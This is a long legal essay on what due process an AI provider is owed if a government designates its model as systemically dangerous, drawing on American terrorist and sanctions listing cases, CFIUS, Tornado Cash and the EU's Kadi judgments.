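# Due process for designating an AI model as systemically dangerous

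## What a designation is and what courts ask of it

A designation is an official decision that a named company, person or product belongs to a legal class that carries consequences. Governments designate terrorist organisations, people under sanctions, financial firms whose collapse could bring down others, very large online platforms, and suppliers they suspect of serving a foreign power. The European Union can now designate AI models too, and American legislators have proposed similar powers. Due process is the American name for the fair procedure a government owes someone before it takes away liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it of the federal government, and the Fourteenth requires it of the states.

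The models at issue are general-purpose systems, mostly large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then write text or computer code, or take actions when they have access to tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model may lose that status within a year. A model's provider is the company or person that develops it and makes it available.

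A designation has a legal effect and a social one. It triggers duties or bans that a legislature has already attached to the class, and customers, banks and investors learn what officials think of the party. In 1951 the Supreme Court considered the US Attorney General's list of "Communist" organisations, in a case that its later decision in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) recounts at length. Justice William Douglas wrote that such a listing was "a determination of status" that other agencies would act on, not mere name-calling by officials. Justice Robert Jackson replied that the organisations themselves had lost no legal right, only audiences, members and donations. He thought the real harm fell on government employees who belonged to them and could lose their jobs. That disagreement persists, and much of the law below is an attempt to settle it.

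One reason to designate particular models, rather than put the same duties on every provider, is expense. Outside testing and heavy security make sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but they would put a small company out of business even if its model had no such capability. Legislators also have trouble describing dangerous capabilities in advance. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do, and designation lets an agency respond to what it finds in a particular model.

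The case for general rules is that a provider can read them before it spends the money. An official who singles out one company gives its rivals an advantage, and may be acting for the wrong reasons. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), a federal trial court ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American AI company, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If the whole industry shares a danger, it is hard to see why only one company should be designated.

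### A rule for everyone, or a decision about one

The choice between the two tools also determines who gets a hearing. In American law, the dividing line comes from two disputes over property taxes in Denver. In the first, the Supreme Court's *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged each adjoining lot a share of the cost. It published a newspaper notice inviting the owners to object in writing within thirty days and promising that the council would hear them. Wolfe Londoner and others submitted a long list of objections, including that some lots were charged more than they gained from the paving. The council then met in a special session, without telling them, and approved the charges. Colorado law gave them no later chance to raise these objections in court.

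The Supreme Court struck the charges down because filing a written complaint was not a hearing. An owner had the right to support the complaint "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

A few years later two state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty per cent, again without hearing anyone. This time the owner who sued lost, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote for the Supreme Court that when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and are protected instead by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number of owners, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

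If a statute imposed testing duties on every model trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetical operations (the EU's AI Act uses 10^25, as a presumption that the provider may try to rebut), no provider could insist on a personal hearing about whether that threshold is sensible. Providers would have their say earlier, through politics or, where an American agency writes the rule, usually through public comment on a draft. At most, a provider could ask to be heard on whether its own model exceeded the threshold, which is largely a matter of counting operations.

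Suppose instead that an agency may designate any model it finds capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon. The finding depends on tests of one model, and the provider may know that the testers used an outdated version or switched off a safeguard that every customer gets. This case is much closer to the paving charge because the facts are specific to one party, the party who knows them best is easy to identify, and a mistake harms only that party.

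The distinction is hard to apply to frontier AI because so few companies can afford to train at that scale. A threshold worded in general terms may cover only four firms, or one. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) describes the boundary as fuzzy and cites *Harris v. Riverside*, a 1990 federal appeals decision. A county had revised its zoning plan knowing that the change would block one person's plans for a property, and the court held that this knowledge was enough to give the person a right to an individual hearing. If an agency set a computing threshold just under the size of one company's newest model, with that company in mind, the company could make the same argument. A court might reject it, because Holmes's owners had to rely on political influence, and the few frontier companies have plenty of it.

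### Is there a protected interest?

When an American court reviews an individual government decision, it asks whether the decision affected an interest that the Constitution protects and, if so, how much procedure that interest required and whether the procedure had to come before the decision took effect. It also asks whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave proper reasons supported by evidence. Judges often stop once one answer settles the case.

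Damage to reputation is the most obvious injury from a designation, but by itself it is not enough to trigger a right to due process. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, had notices posted in every liquor shop in town forbidding sales or gifts of liquor to one resident for a year. State law allowed this for people whose "excessive drinking" caused certain kinds of trouble. The resident got no warning and no hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that notice and an opportunity to be heard are essential when the state attaches "a badge of infamy" to someone.

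Five years later the Court read that sentence narrowly. A broad reading would have given a constitutional claim to anyone an official had insulted. Police chiefs in and around Louisville, Kentucky, had sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a photograph of Edward Charles Davis III, a newspaper photographer. Davis had been arrested for shoplifting once but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out, and his supervisor warned him not to get into such a situation again. The Supreme Court held that he might have an ordinary defamation claim under state law but had no due process claim, because the flyer had not changed his legal position. It distinguished the earlier case on the ground that the woman in Hartford had lost the right to buy liquor like everyone else.

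Lawyers call the resulting doctrine stigma-plus. The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a federal appeals decision about a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, requires a party to show either harm to its reputation together with the loss of a benefit it had a legal right to, or a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the party out of its chosen trade. Being barred from consideration for government contracts is the standard example of a lost right, and the party need not name a contract it was about to win. Corporations count as persons for this purpose.

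So a government website that only listed a model as dangerous would probably resemble the Louisville flyer, however badly the listing hurt sales. If the listing also barred federal agencies from buying the model, the provider would have its "plus". A designation that only adds duties, such as yearly audits that competitors don't face, seems likely to qualify as a change of legal status too, but the cases above all involve exclusion from something. A provider might not need the doctrine to challenge a ban on distributing a model already on the market, since the ban would interfere fairly directly with its property.

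### How much procedure, and when

A party with a protected interest is entitled to some procedure, but how much varies. Courts usually decide how much is due with a method from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency reviewed Eldridge's medical reports and wrote to him that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and invited further evidence. Eldridge disputed the decision in writing, but the agency stopped his disability benefits anyway. He sued, arguing that he should have had an evidentiary hearing first.

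The Court weighed three things, which together make up the Mathews test:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. His interest was real, since a final answer could take more than a year, but disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and he would receive back payments if he eventually won. The decision to stop benefits depended mostly on written reports by medical specialists, so the Supreme Court thought that an oral hearing would add less than it would in a case that depended on a witness's truthfulness. The procedure that the Court approved matters as much for later cases as the result. Before payments stopped, the agency told people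 of the proposed decision, gave them a summary of the evidence, let them see the file and accepted a written response.

Roughly, the balance favours an extra safeguard when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, *L* is the party's loss from a wrong decision, and *C* is the burden the safeguard places on the government and the public. As a hypothetical example, if a hearing cuts the risk of a false designation (designating a model that is not dangerous) from 10 to 6 per cent, and the provider stands to lose $500 million, the hearing is worth up to $20 million. Judges rarely do this calculation, but it shows that the argument over AI will be about *C*. For a benefits office, *C* is mostly staff time. For a frontier model, it includes any harm the model does while the hearing goes on, so the government's case for less procedure rests partly on the danger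 that the provider disputes.

The medical analogy is helpful up to a point. Model test reports are technical, so a written exchange between experts may well be the best way to find mistakes in them. But a provider that loses a year of sales would not ordinarily be compensated afterwards, and a designation based on whether officials trust a company's managers is not much like a decision based on medical reports.

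The procedure normally has to come before the decision, but the urgency exception lets notice come afterward when the government shows a specific need to act at once. The D.C. Circuit cites a 1974 Supreme Court case in which officials seized a yacht without warning its owner. A warning could have allowed the yacht to be sailed away, just as it would give the holder of a bank account time to empty it. The government has to explain why notifying this particular party first would defeat the purpose of the decision; a general appeal to national security is not enough. The government would have a fairly good explanation if a provider were about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone could then copy them. Its explanation would be much weaker for a provider that had been selling access through its own servers for six months.

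### The statute, the reasons and the evidence

An agency can lawfully designate a party only if that party fits the class the legislature defined, however fair the agency's procedure is. The Pentagon used a statute about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, but the Northern District of California held that a supplier's open refusal to accept contract terms was not such a risk. Likewise, if a statute on dangerous models covers those that "materially increase" the risk of a biological attack, an agency cannot use it against a model just because the model writes convincing propaganda.

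Courts then look at the agency's reasoning, under what American lawyers call arbitrary-and-capricious review. The judge asks whether the agency reasoned properly and followed its own standards, not whether it was right. Under the test the Northern District of California applied, an agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. For example, an agency would probably lose if its published guidance promised to consider a model's safeguards but it designated the model on raw test scores alone.

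Courts review an agency's factual findings for substantial evidence, which means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. This is a low threshold, despite the name. If one competent laboratory reports that a model helped novices through a dangerous procedure and two others find no such effect, the agency may generally believe the first if it explains why, so a provider can lose even when it has the better experts.

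Even a provider that wins in court may stay designated for a while. In American law, a court can cancel the decision (vacatur) or leave it in force while the agency redoes it (remand without vacatur). The D.C. Circuit ordered remand without vacatur for the company on the Pentagon's list.

### The European counterparts

European Union law offers similar protection, with less dispute over who is entitled to it. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before the EU's institutions take an individual measure that would affect that person adversely. The person does not have to prove stigma or a "plus". The right applies to individual measures and not to general legislation, which is part of the distinction the Denver cases draw in America. The same article gives the person access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy.

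The duty to state reasons appears both there and in the EU's founding treaties. The reasons have to be specific enough for the party to decide whether to go to court and for the judges to review the decision if it does. A notice that a model "presents systemic risks", with no indication of which risks or what evidence, would probably be too vague for either purpose.

Article 47 of the Charter adds the right to an effective remedy before a court, which European judges call effective judicial protection. It constrains officials most when they rely on secret material, because judges who see only the conclusion cannot check the facts behind it. The EU courts defer more on complex technical assessments and mostly look for a manifest error, a standard similar to the American one. Britain, now outside the EU, relies on the common-law duty to act fairly and on the European Convention on Human Rights,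 a separate treaty that also guarantees a fair hearing in disputes over civil rights.

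## Terrorist and sanctions lists in American courts, 1996 to 2025

Much of what American courts require before a national-security listing comes from lawsuits by one Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI). The PMOI dates from the early 1960s, wants to overthrow the Iranian government, and for years kept an armed wing in Iraq. The State Department designated it a foreign terrorist organisation in October 1997. Between 1999 and 2010 the D.C. Circuit decided five cases brought by the PMOI or a political body allied with it. They won two but stayed on the list until 2012.

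The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 lets the Secretary of State designate a group as a foreign terrorist organization after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorist activity, and that this activity threatens Americans or national security. The Treasury can then have banks block the group's money, its foreign members cannot enter the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it support commits a crime. Originally, the Secretary had to notify congressional leaders seven days before a designation but did not have to notify the group. The record could include press reports, hearsay, and classified material shown to the court but not to the group. A group had thirty days to sue, and the court would then review a record that the group had no part in making.

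The D.C. Circuit heard the PMOI's first challenge together with one by Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, and rejected both in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (1999). Before summarising the file, Judge Raymond Randolph warned that its contents "may or may not be facts". But the court held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States had no constitutional rights, so the groups could rely only on the statute. It treated the finding about national security as a political judgment that judges could not review. On the other two findings, it asked only whether the Secretary had enough information in front of her to reach her conclusion.

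### Notice before the decision

When the designation came up for renewal in 1999, Secretary Madeleine Albright added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, on the ground that it was the PMOI under another name. This helped the PMOI, because the Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001) (*NCRI*), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the two bodies were one, so if the Council was present in the United States, the PMOI was too, and both could claim due process.

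The government compared the listing to the Louisville shoplifting flyer, which had damaged only a reputation. The court disagreed, because a designated group also loses the right to hold a bank account. That loss was enough to decide the point, and the judges did not settle whether the entry ban or the ban on support would also have been sufficient.

The government then argued under the Mathews test that the risk of error was already low, since the Secretary had to consult two other departments and notify Congress. Judge David Sentelle answered that telling other officials is no substitute for telling the party. He also said the government had confused what procedure a party gets with when it gets it. Secrecy could justify withholding classified documents, but it didn't justify waiting until after the decision to tell the party about the unclassified ones. He sketched a short letter that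 would tell a group the Secretary was considering designation, summarise the unclassified file and invite contrary evidence. The judges could not see how sending it would damage foreign policy, especially when the recipient had already been on the list for two years.

Under the fairly modest rule set in *NCRI*, a Secretary who tentatively decides to designate a group must give it prior notice, disclose the unclassified items she intends to rely on, and let it rebut them at least in writing. She need not hold a trial-like hearing or reveal classified evidence. *NCRI* also introduced the urgency exception for listings, which allows the Secretary to give notice afterwards if she shows the court a "particularized need". She had not tried to show one in that case. The judges had in mind a 1988 case about the closure of a Palestinian information office in Washington, in which they had accepted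 that fast-moving foreign relations justified acting without a prior hearing.

The two groups had won, but the court left them on the list. It admitted that strictly applying its own reasoning could require it to revoke the designations. It remanded the designations without vacating them because of the government's security concerns, and because they would expire that October anyway. The Secretary let both groups respond to the unclassified record, and on 24 September 2001, three and a half months after the judgment, he reinstated the PMOI's designation. The PMOI lost its next challenge in the D.C. Circuit in 2003, and the Council lost there in 2004.

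### A chance to answer the government's evidence

Congress ended the two-year expiry of designations in 2004. A designation now lasts until the Secretary revokes it, and the listed group has to start most reassessments. After two years, the group may petition for revocation with evidence that circumstances have changed, and the Secretary has 180 days to answer. If the group files no petition for five years, the Secretary must review the designation anyway, but no court can review that decision.

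The PMOI petitioned in July 2008. It said that it had renounced violence in 2001, given up its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003 and passed on intelligence about Iran's nuclear programme. State Department officials met its representatives in October and accepted further submissions. In January 2009 the Secretary refused the petition, and told the group one day before publishing the refusal. The PMOI received a summary of the evidence only after the decision, and the summary was twenty pages long and heavily redacted. The government released more evidence during the lawsuit, some of it on the day the group's opening brief was due. This material included an allegation that the PMOI had trained women for suicide attacks in Karbala.

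So the group had been able to submit its own evidence but not to answer the government's. In *People’s Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that this fell short of what *NCRI* required. The government argued that 180 days was too little time to declassify documents in advance, and the court replied that a statutory deadline cannot override the Constitution. The government also called the error harmless, because the most important evidence was classified and the group could never have seen it. But the government's lawyer had conceded that the Secretary relied on the record as a whole, and a convincing answer to the unclassified part might have changed how she read the classified part.

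The court also criticized the evidence in the file. One report of a possible plan to attack Baghdad's international zone included a note that its ultimate sources were unknown. The Secretary had cited an indictment for fundraising fraud without explaining whether she treated it as terrorist activity, evidence of capability, or evidence of intent. On remand she had to identify the sources she considered credible and connect what they reported to particular parts of the statute. An agency relying on AI test reports might likewise have to say which results it believed and which of the dangers named in the statute each one helped to prove.

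Judge Karen Henderson, concurring, thought the classified evidence was enough to support the listing. She would have upheld it if she had been confident that the Secretary relied on that evidence alone. The majority pointed out that no earlier terrorist-list case had decided whether a designation can depend critically on classified evidence, because the unclassified record had been sufficient in each. The 2010 decision did not decide the question either.

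The listing again stayed in force while the Secretary reconsidered. Almost two years later she had still not decided, so the PMOI returned to court to force a decision. In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit gave her four months to decide and said it would set aside the designation if she did not. The State Department removed the group from the list that September.

### Freezing the money first

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a separate and much longer list, the Specially Designated Nationals list. It usually acts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block property in which foreign countries or foreign nationals have an interest once he has declared a national emergency. The President sets out the grounds in an executive order. OFAC then compiles a memorandum of evidence against a person or company and publishes the name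 on the list. In a case about sanctions on a sector of the economy, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the effect as a freeze on all the party's assets in the United States or under the control of anyone there. Americans may not deal with the party unless OFAC licenses an exception.

A listed party normally receives notice with the freeze or after it, and can then ask OFAC to reconsider. The party may argue that the evidence was insufficient, or offer to make a change, such as removing a particular director. It can file any number of requests, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Fernando Zevallos v. Barack Obama* (2015). If OFAC refuses, the party can go to court.

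The government freezes assets before notifying the owner because the owner could otherwise move them, the same danger as in the yacht case. In 2002 a federal trial court in Washington accepted that reason for the freeze on the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity in Texas. The argument is hard to fault for bank deposits, but it applies only until the bank blocks the account. After that, explaining the freeze to the owner does not help the money escape. Two later cases depended on how long OFAC could keep giving the owner little explanation.

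In February 2006 OFAC froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, pending an investigation. The sanctions statute allows such a freeze without a designation. The following year OFAC told the charity that it had provisionally decided to designate it. In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009), a federal trial court in Ohio held that OFAC had violated due process by failing to give the charity adequate notice of its reasons and a meaningful chance to answer them. The court also held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so OFAC should have shown probable cause and obtained a warrant. When the judge ruled on the remedy in 2010, he told the government to declassify or summarise its secret evidence or, if it could do neither, to let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. He did not immediately order the money released. The case ended in a settlement.

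The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon was the American branch of a Saudi charity. Federal agents searched its offices in February 2004 in a financial-crimes investigation, and OFAC froze its assets the next day, according to the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit organisations. OFAC designated the branch that September and redesignated it in 2008. For most of that time, OFAC disclosed only one of its three reasons. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that OFAC had violated due process by giving its reasons so late and so incompletely.

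The Ninth Circuit then went further than the D.C. Circuit. It held that OFAC could use classified evidence but had to consider ways to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. With a summary, the party knows roughly what it has to answer. A cleared lawyer can spot a mistranslation or a mistaken identity but usually may not ask the client about it, which is a serious limit when only the client knows the facts.

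The charity nevertheless stayed on the list. The court found substantial evidence for two of OFAC's three reasons and was confident that better notice and access would not have changed the outcome, so it called the due process violation harmless. It also found a Fourth Amendment violation and sent that issue back to the trial court to decide on a remedy, if any. In a letter to Congress explaining why the government would not appeal, Attorney General Eric Holder observed that the charity might never obtain any relief (U.S. Department of Justice, 2012). The court did rule for a community group from southern Oregon that wanted to hold joint press conferences and public classes with the charity. It held that the government could not ban that kind of coordinated speech with a domestic organisation.

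The two appeals courts therefore disagree, at least in approach, about harmless error. The D.C. Circuit will not guess what a party might have said if it had seen the evidence in time. The Ninth Circuit was willing to, though it had less to guess at because the charity had by then spent years in litigation and knew the reasons. If the listing stays in force during the remand, the D.C. Circuit's stricter approach takes up some government staff time but does not reduce the public's protection.

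### The same rule for a commercial company

The cases so far concerned groups that the government accused of supporting violence. Ralls was an American company with Chinese owners, and nobody accused it of a crime. In 2012 it bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews such purchases for security risks. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building. On 28 September 2012 President Barack Obama prohibited the deal and ordered Ralls to sell the four companies.

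In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit found that the President's order against Ralls's purchase took away the company's property without due process. Ralls had answered the committee's questions and submitted material of its own, but it had never seen the evidence against the purchase. The court would not review the President's conclusion that the purchase threatened national security, but it could review the procedure. It held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President acted. A company that has not seen the evidence can only guess at the government's concern and may devote its whole submission to the wrong one.

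On remand, the trial court ordered the committee to disclose its unclassified information, let Ralls rebut it in writing and then update its recommendation to the President, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the committee produced 3,487 pages in November 2014. Before that, Ralls had seen none of the evidence behind the decision. Ralls did not win back the right to build, and the parties settled in 2015.

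*Ralls* is probably the closest of these precedents to an AI provider's situation. The company was an ordinary business, its loss was commercial, and the government was concerned about what might happen in future. The D.C. Circuit relied on the case in 2026 when it extended the same minimum to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

### Why a winner stays on the list

Fernando Zevallos founded the Peruvian airline Aero Continente. President George W. Bush designated him a significant foreign narcotics trafficker in June 2004, and a Peruvian court later sentenced him to twenty years in prison. He asked OFAC to delist him at least three times by 2013, according to the National Law Review's *DC Circuit Affirms OFAC’s Broad Discretion to Deny De-Listing Requests* (2015). OFAC refused, partly because of newspaper articles about the recent seizure of assets that he still controlled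 in Panama. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. It accepted OFAC's use of news reports and asked only whether OFAC had acted reasonably on the evidence it had.

The same court called this standard "highly deferential" when it rejected a claim by Ayman Joumaa, whom OFAC had accused of laundering as much as $200 million a month in drug money (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Challengers still lose under it. In July 2026 a trial court ruled against Luis Martinez Morales, a former Guatemalan official whom OFAC had listed for corruption (Global Sanctions, *US District Court dismisses former Guatemalan official’s delisting claim*, 2026).

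Procedural victories change little, largely because courts defer to agencies on the facts. When a court orders an agency to disclose its file and hear the listed party's response, the agency can comply, reach the same conclusion, and return to judges who will accept any reasonable reading of the evidence. Judges are also reluctant to lift a listing in the meantime, because money released by mistake can't be recovered. The agency therefore risks little by skipping a required procedure. In 2009 the State Department withheld the unclassified record from the PMOI until after its decision, although the same court had ordered it to disclose such a record to the group eight years earlier.

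The government can reasonably respond that most of these parties may well have belonged on the list, and that releasing a terrorist group's funds because a letter went out late would punish the public for an official's mistake. That argument is strongest when the evidence is good and the agency corrects its procedure quickly, and much weaker after two years of silence. Courts will rarely correct a factual mistake themselves, so the written rebuttal to the agency is often the party's only real chance to get one corrected. Its timing therefore matters more than the modest wording of *NCRI* might suggest.

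### Software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer", was removed from the sanctions list entirely, on a legal ground unrelated to notice. Transfers on the Ethereum network appear on a public ledger, so anyone who connects an address to a person can trace that person's payments. A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount, say 100 units of the currency, in a shared pool and receives a secret key. Later the user uses the key to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits.

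The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run when someone sends them a transaction. The developers could alter them at first, but permanently gave up that ability in 2020, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. This left at least twenty programs that no one can change, remove or switch off.

North Korean hackers, who had stolen nearly a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, used the pools to launder money. OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022 and replaced that listing three months later with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. OFAC described Tornado Cash as an entity run through an association of token-holders, although the token-holders could vote only on side features and had no power over the pools. Six users sued, including one who had wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers finding out who he was.

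In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for Treasury. It accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity with an interest in the smart contracts, and that the contracts were property. It compared them to vending machines, which make a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin.

The Fifth Circuit reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute allows the President to block "property", and the court held that property must be something a person can own. An owner can normally keep other people out, and nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. The North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money with the sanctions in force. The court rejected the vending machine comparison because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

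Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The judges replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with code. They added that a service involves human effort, and that the programs were more like a tool someone might use to provide one. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency can therefore expect very little deference on what "property" means, though it can still expect great deference on whether someone laundered money.

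A serious objection to this result is that it helps launderers, since developers can put a tool beyond the statute by giving up control of it. The sanctions may also have done some good, because a mixer hides people only if many others use it, and the ban kept law-abiding Americans from using it. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the government's concerns were legitimate, but noted that the statute dates from 1977 and said that updating it was a job for Congress.

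Treasury did remove Tornado Cash from the list, on 21 March 2025, almost four months after it lost the case. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) quotes Treasury as citing "novel legal and policy issues". Treasury then argued that the case was moot. Judge Robert Pitman disagreed, because Treasury had described the delisting as discretionary and had not ruled out sanctioning Tornado Cash again. On 28 April he declared the designation unlawful and permanently barred its enforcement, as CoinDesk reported in *Tornado Cash Can’t Be Sanctioned Again, Texas Judge Rules* (2025). Another hearing could not have made the designation lawful, because Congress had never granted Treasury the power to impose it.

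The ruling is narrow. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could list, and its reasoning would probably not protect software that an organisation still partly controls, as the law firm BCLP noted in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. A parallel case in the Eleventh Circuit might have produced a second opinion, but the parties dropped it in July 2025 (Keely, 2025, *Crypto Group, Treasury Drop 11th Circ. Tornado Cash Case*). People can also still be sanctioned. The delisting notice from OFAC (2025) kept Roman Semenov, one of the developers, on the list and removed only one of the grounds against him.

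A statute written for persons and their property may therefore not cover a thing that nobody controls. This argument would not help a company that runs an AI model on its own servers, because the company can change the model or shut it down. The argument fits a model with published weights better, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But developers often publish weights under a licence and may claim rights in them, so a court could still find a property interest. A legislature could avoid the question by placing duties on the people who develop, host or distribute a designated model. Those duties would bind anyone the government could find, but they would not delete the copies already on other people's computers.

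## Sanctions lists at the United Nations, in the European Union and in Britain, 2001 to 2026

Listings can spread from one country to the rest of the world in about a week. On 12 October 2001 OFAC listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism. A United Nations committee added him to its list on 17 October at the United States' request, and the European Union copied the UN entry two days later. Nobody warned him or showed him any evidence. He came off the UN list in October 2012 and the American one in November 2014. He also won two cases in the EU's highest court, *Kadi I* and *Kadi II*, which still determine how much evidence a European sanctions listing needs.

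The Security Council set up the UN list under a 1999 resolution against the Taliban and later extended it to Al-Qaeda. A committee of the Council's fifteen members ran it. In the early years a government could propose a name with very little explanation, and the name went on the list if no committee member objected within 48 hours. Every UN member then had to freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry. The committee did not have to notify anyone or give reasons, and no tribunal heard appeals. To get off the list, a person had to persuade their own government to ask, and one objection on the committee could block the request.

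Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres in Switzerland. Because he was on the sanctions list, Switzerland would not let him cross its territory, so for several years he could hardly leave. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 without charges, but he stayed on the list until 2009. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated his rights.

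The UN changed its procedure slowly. From March 2007, a listed person could send a request for removal to a UN office without going through a government. In 2008, the Council told the committee to publish a short summary of its reasons for each listing, including existing ones.

### The right to reasons

The PMOI won the first important European ruling. In 2002 the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, put the group on the EU's second terrorist list, for which the EU chooses the names itself. In *Organisation des Modjahedines du peuple d'Iran v Council* (2006), usually called *OMPI* after the group's French initials, the EU court now called the General Court annulled the listing. The Council had given the group no reasons, and at the hearing neither its lawyers nor Britain's could say clearly which national decision against the group the listing relied on.

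The General Court accepted, as American courts have, that a first freeze has to come as a surprise. The authority may therefore give its reasons with the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. Before any later decision to keep the name on the list, it has to disclose its new evidence and hear the party. European judges presume that the authority needs to act before hearing the party in every first freeze, though not in a renewal. American judges applying the urgency exception make no such presumption. The European presumption seems hard to extend to a designation that freezes nothing, such as one that requires a provider to test its model.

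*OMPI* did not help Kadi directly, because the UN had chosen his name and the EU had no discretion to leave it out. The General Court had dismissed his case in 2005 for that reason. It thought it could review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision only against the few rules of international law that bind every state without exception. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Communities reversed that judgment in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008). It held that an EU regulation has to respect fundamental rights even when the EU adopts it to obey the UN. The EU Council had not shown Kadi or the judges any evidence against him. The court annulled his listing but kept it in force for up to three months so that the Council could correct the procedure.

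The EU used almost all of that time. On 22 October 2008 the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent Kadi the UN committee's few-paragraph summary of reasons and gave him until 10 November to comment. He answered every allegation, asked for the evidence, and enclosed documents showing that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him. The Commission relisted him on 28 November and replied to his comments ten days later.

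### What the court required for each reason

Kadi sued again and won an annulment in the General Court in 2010. The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed, supported by thirteen other member states. They argued that judges who re-examined UN listings would be taking over the Security Council's job, and that states would face conflicting duties under UN and EU law. The objection is serious because a sanctions list has much less effect if each region applies its own version. In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), or *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless upheld the annulment and examined each allegation in the UN summary.

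| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| He helped to found the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity with links to a forerunner of Al-Qaeda, which joined Al-Qaeda in 2001 | The foundation did relief work and had closed by 1998 at the latest | Specific enough, but no evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired a man who had agreements with Osama bin Laden to run the foundation's European offices | He hired him for refugee work and had no reason to suspect him | Perhaps enough to list him in 2002, but too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008 |
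| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man, and had given no such support | Specific enough, but nothing to show that the statement was accurate |
| People may have planned an attack at a Sarajevo bank in which he was a major shareholder | The investment was commercial, and Saudi authorities had never questioned him about it | A suspicion can be a valid reason, but no evidence supported this one |
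| His Albanian companies passed money to extremists | He denied it | Too vague, with no company, date or recipient identified |

The Commission had never possessed the evidence behind the summary. The General Court had treated the failure to disclose it as a violation in itself, but the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, because an authority cannot disclose evidence it does not have. Instead, it required the authority to show that its reasons are well founded, so the listed person does not have to disprove them. Judges can ask for the evidence, even if it is secret. If the authority can't supply it, they decide on the material they have and disregard any reason they cannot confirm.

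The court's requirement of a "sufficiently solid factual basis" means that judges must verify the facts, not just ask whether the allegations would justify a listing if true. In *OMPI* the General Court had described the test for the evidence as whether it was accurate, reliable and consistent.

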